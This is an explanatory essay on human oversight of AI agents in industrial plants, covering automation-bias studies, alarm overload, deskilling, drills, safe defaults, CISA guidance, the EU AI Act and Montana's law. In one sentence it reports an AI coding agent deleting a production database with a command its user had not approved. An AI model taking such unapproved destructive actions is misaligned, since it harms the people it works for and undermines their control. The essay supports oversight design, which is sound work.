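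In one experiment, volunteers watched an automated engine-monitoring system while doing other tasks. They caught about 33 per cent of the faults the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82 per cent when its reliability alternated between high and low. In a second experiment, volunteers whose only task was to watch the engines caught nearly all the faults. The problem therefore seems to be how people divide their attention between tasks, which control-room operators nearly always have to do.

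*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, tested 80 students in a similar simulation. Some had a computer aid that pointed out events and recommended responses, and the others had only instruments. When the aid failed to mention an event, its users missed the event 41 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for students without the aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, its users followed it 65 per cent of the time, even though instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

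Expertise does not remove the effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 44 doctors worked on six written cases with advice from a language model. All of the doctors had taken a course on using AI and were free to ignore the advice. For half of them, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on diagnosis, compared with 85 per cent for the others.

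None of these people ran a refinery or a power grid. Control-room operators know their equipment, work in teams and practise for emergencies, so their error rates could be much lower. The doctors are the closest comparison for an operator reviewing a language model's proposals, because they were experts with the evidence in front of them and the authority to disagree.

### Too many alarms and too many requests

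In the 11 minutes before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. EEMUA, an association of companies that run such plants, recommends an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation.

AI can add to operators' workload by raising false alarms. CISA warns that these can distract operators, lead them into further mistakes and cause unnecessary downtime. It advises plant owners to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real events. Suppose a monitoring program checks 1,000 commands a day, one of which is dangerous. If it flags 95 per cent of dangerous commands and 2 per cent of safe ones, it raises about 21 alerts a day, about 20 of them false. An operator who has dismissed 20 false alerts that day will probably dismiss the real one too.

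*Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 93 per cent of the permission requests they see. Most of these requests may be harmless, so the approval rate alone does not show whether users read them before approving.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users, which means they had moved from approving actions beforehand to supervising the agent as it worked. This is reasonable for code, which a programmer can usually restore from an earlier version, but it was not reasonable for Alexey Grigorev's servers, where an agent deleted the production database with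 a command he had not approved.

The number of requests alone can make approval meaningless. An operator who receives 300 requests in an eight-hour shift has an average of 96 seconds for each, even if they do no other work.

### Loss of manual skill

After a veto, the operator often has to run the equipment by hand. CISA expects that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) had already pointed out that automation takes away operators' daily practice but still requires them to take over in the most difficult situations.

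*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

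In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and handling were rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. This suggests that the tank's operator would remember how to close the valve but might be slow to realise that the level sensor had stuck.

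### Fewer approvals, drills and safe defaults

An operator can cut the number of approvals by letting fixed rules decide the easy cases. If rules permit 285 of the 300 daily requests, the operator can spend 10 minutes on each of the remaining 15 in less than a third of the shift. Human approval best suits actions that nobody can undo and that can wait, such as deleting a backup.

Choosing well which requests operators review should also help them recognise the bad ones. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. Airports deal with this by inserting pictures of fake weapons into the X-ray images that screeners examine. A plant could also insert fake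 bad requests and count how many the operators refuse, as long as the gate blocks those requests even if an operator approves them.

An experiment in process control gives drills some direct support. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated plant with a program that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the program make mistakes during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly than the others, though not always thoroughly enough. Merely telling people that the program could fail was less effective than letting them experience a failure. A drill for an AI agent should therefore include wrong proposals as well as a complete loss of the agent, and should measure how long the operator takes to respond.

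CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against other evidence, including voltage readings, vibration sensors and their own senses. It also recommends written procedures for intervening.

Every request also needs a default for when nobody answers. Trains with vigilance devices, for example, have long braked automatically when the driver does not respond. As with missing sensor readings, the right default depends on the action.

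The default must also take effect no later than $t_{available} - t_{plant}$, so that it has time to work. If the tank's valve needs 2 of the 20 minutes to close, the system can wait at most 18 minutes for an answer. In practice it should wait less, to leave a margin for a slow valve.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

CISA, Australia's cyber agency and other partners have published the most detailed official advice on human control of AI in industrial plants. In this voluntary guidance, they advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, because of both safety and delays. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them.

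That warning also counts against relying on the operator, because adding one does not solve a problem that can develop faster than they notice it. CISA's other measures matter more for fast processes. Where AI changes the control logic, CISA suggests using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the plant's state to decide when a person must step in. In the tank, for example, the agent might run the pump freely while the level is between 2.5 and 3.5 metres and need an operator's agreement outside that range.

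CISA also tells operators to set thresholds for returning to a system without AI, such as a minimum level of AI performance or safety, but leaves the values to each plant. For the tank, the simple level controller could take over if the two level sensors differ by more than 10 centimetres, if the agent has sent no command for a minute, or if the flood protection trips. The handover should be automatic, since an operator may not notice any of these in time.

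Safety and incident plans should include ways to "bypass or replace" the AI. Bypassing here means taking the agent out of the control loop, not switching off a protective function. CISA wants supplier contracts to specify when operators can switch AI features off, and the operator to control the switch. Without such a term, a plant could find that its new controller does not work without the AI.

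CISA is unusually firm that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they can invent plausible but false information. A language model that decided whether to end emergency cooling would clearly be making a safety decision. One that proposed purity targets for a distillation column arguably would not be, if a fixed gate and an independent shutdown system determined what was safe. The guidance does not define "safety decisions", so operators have to work out for themselves which decisions count.

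The US National Security Agency, which co-wrote the guidance, summarised the advice more simply as including a person in critical decisions (NSA, 2025). That summary doesn't account for time. Responding to a short circuit is a critical decision, but it must be made too quickly for a person to take part.

### What European law requires

The most specific legal duty is in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024. Providers of high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware that they may trust it too much, and disregard or override its output. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state with a button or similar procedure. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence,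 training and authority.

Neither article sets a response time. A stop button that an operator could never reach in time might satisfy the wording about a button, but it would hardly meet the requirement for effective oversight.

These duties do not yet apply. According to the National Law Review, they were due to take effect for critical infrastructure on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them without changing Article 14:

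| AI system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk systems in critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in products under EU safety laws | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other older high-risk systems | Only after a significant change in design |

Under the rule in the last row, a private company that puts an agent into service in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design may never have to comply.

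Organisations that provide or use AI must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, but since the 2026 amendment they do not have to guarantee any particular level of understanding.

The regulation also moved machinery to a list of products to which most of the AI Act, including Article 14, does not apply directly. The Commission can instead add the relevant requirements to the EU rules on machinery.

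### Which infrastructure agents European law covers

AI used in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic, or in critical digital infrastructure is high-risk only if it is a "safety component". Under the 2026 regulation, this means a component whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. AI used only for purposes such as efficiency or convenience does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

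The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) take a narrower view. The Commission published them in May, before the regulation changed the definition. They focus on whether the AI itself directly protects the infrastructure. They cover an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network and an AI that triggers a safe stop, but not a tool that optimises performance. They also consider whether a backup system would prevent the harm, and they apply only to organisations that a member state has formally identified as critical.

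An agent that runs the town's pump to save electricity is hard to classify. Its purpose suggests that it is not a safety component, but its failure could flood a street, which suggests that it is. The independent flood protection would probably stop the flood, which under the draft guidelines counts against classifying the agent as high-risk. The law might therefore require human oversight of an AI that protects the tank but not of the AI most likely to overfill it. This makes some sense because conventional protection is better than a stop button, but only if the protection works.

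The European Commission excludes AI used solely for cybersecurity, but an operator who installed an agent like Le and Stadler's would be unwise to rely on that exclusion. Their agent defends the network by restarting the processes that run the tanks, so a mistake could cut off a town's water.

### Montana's law on AI-controlled infrastructure

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires an organisation whose critical infrastructure is controlled wholly or partly by a "critical artificial intelligence system" to develop a reasonable risk management policy, but it does not require a human veto. The organisation must consider a recognised framework, such as NIST's, and a plan prepared under federal requirements is enough. The Act took effect on approval.

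The organisation's duty to develop the policy begins only after it has deployed the system. The act sets no deadline for developing the policy and no penalty for failing to. It defines critical AI as a system that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", but it does not define that phrase. It excludes certain technologies that communicate in natural language to give information or recommendations, if their terms of use prohibit unlawful content. It is unclear whether this exclusion covers a language-model agent that also operates a pump. The same provision now appears in the Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025).

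The Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) was much stronger before it was amended. The deleted text, printed in an amended version, would have required operators to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". Operators would also have had to consider what a full shutdown might disrupt, and annually review and test a plan for running the facility without the AI. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* notes that lawmakers removed the shutdown requirement and kept only the risk management policy.

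The deleted version was close to good engineering practice because it required a fallback and a yearly test, and took into account that stopping can itself cause harm. Its main weakness was the phrase "reasonable amount of time", which could mean 20 minutes for a water tank but has no useful meaning for a short circuit.

### Should a person have the final veto?

People can know things that no sensor reports, such as that a repair crew is inside a tank. They are also less likely than a second language model to make the same mistakes as the first. A column in HSToday, a US news site on homeland security, argues that AI should add to traditional controls, not replace them. It calls for manual overrides, independent monitoring and an operator who can take back control, rather than a person who is only nominally "in the loop".

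Human operators are slow to react and easily come to trust a system that usually works. They can also veto the right action, as the operators at Three Mile Island did when they reduced the emergency cooling. A rule that a person always makes the final decision would have made that mistake easier.

Each argument is right about some actions. A person should have the final veto over restarting a plant after a trip and over irreversible actions that can wait, such as deleting the last backup. A relay has to respond to a short circuit on its own. In intermediate cases, such as the tank, an operator can have the first chance to intervene, with an independent protection system acting if time runs out.

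Pendleton and colleagues raise a different objection, that there may be no human operators left to use the veto. They expect AI to displace human labour gradually, which would make infrastructure more dependent on AI and harder to return to human control. They compare this with utilities, which began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. They want safeguards now, before changing course becomes too expensive.

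Cutting staff weakens a veto well before all the operators are gone, because each remaining operator has to cover more sites. Suppose each site needs an operator's attention for 10 minutes once a day, at a random time. When a site needs attention, an operator who covers 5 sites will be busy with another one about 3 per cent of the time. With 50 sites, the figure is about 35 per cent. In a storm, when many sites need attention at once, most of them will have to wait.

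The forecast could be wrong, since a utility can decide to keep its operators. But if it stops training new ones because it expects AI to replace them, it cannot easily reverse that decision ten years later. Price (2026), in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, warns that training and career paths for essential work could collapse if employers assume that permanent automation is close, and proposes a reserve of essential workers. Reserve control-room operators would need regular practice on the actual equipment. Before a utility removes a post, it should also repeat its emergency drills with the smaller crew, and keep the post if that crew takes too long to use the veto.
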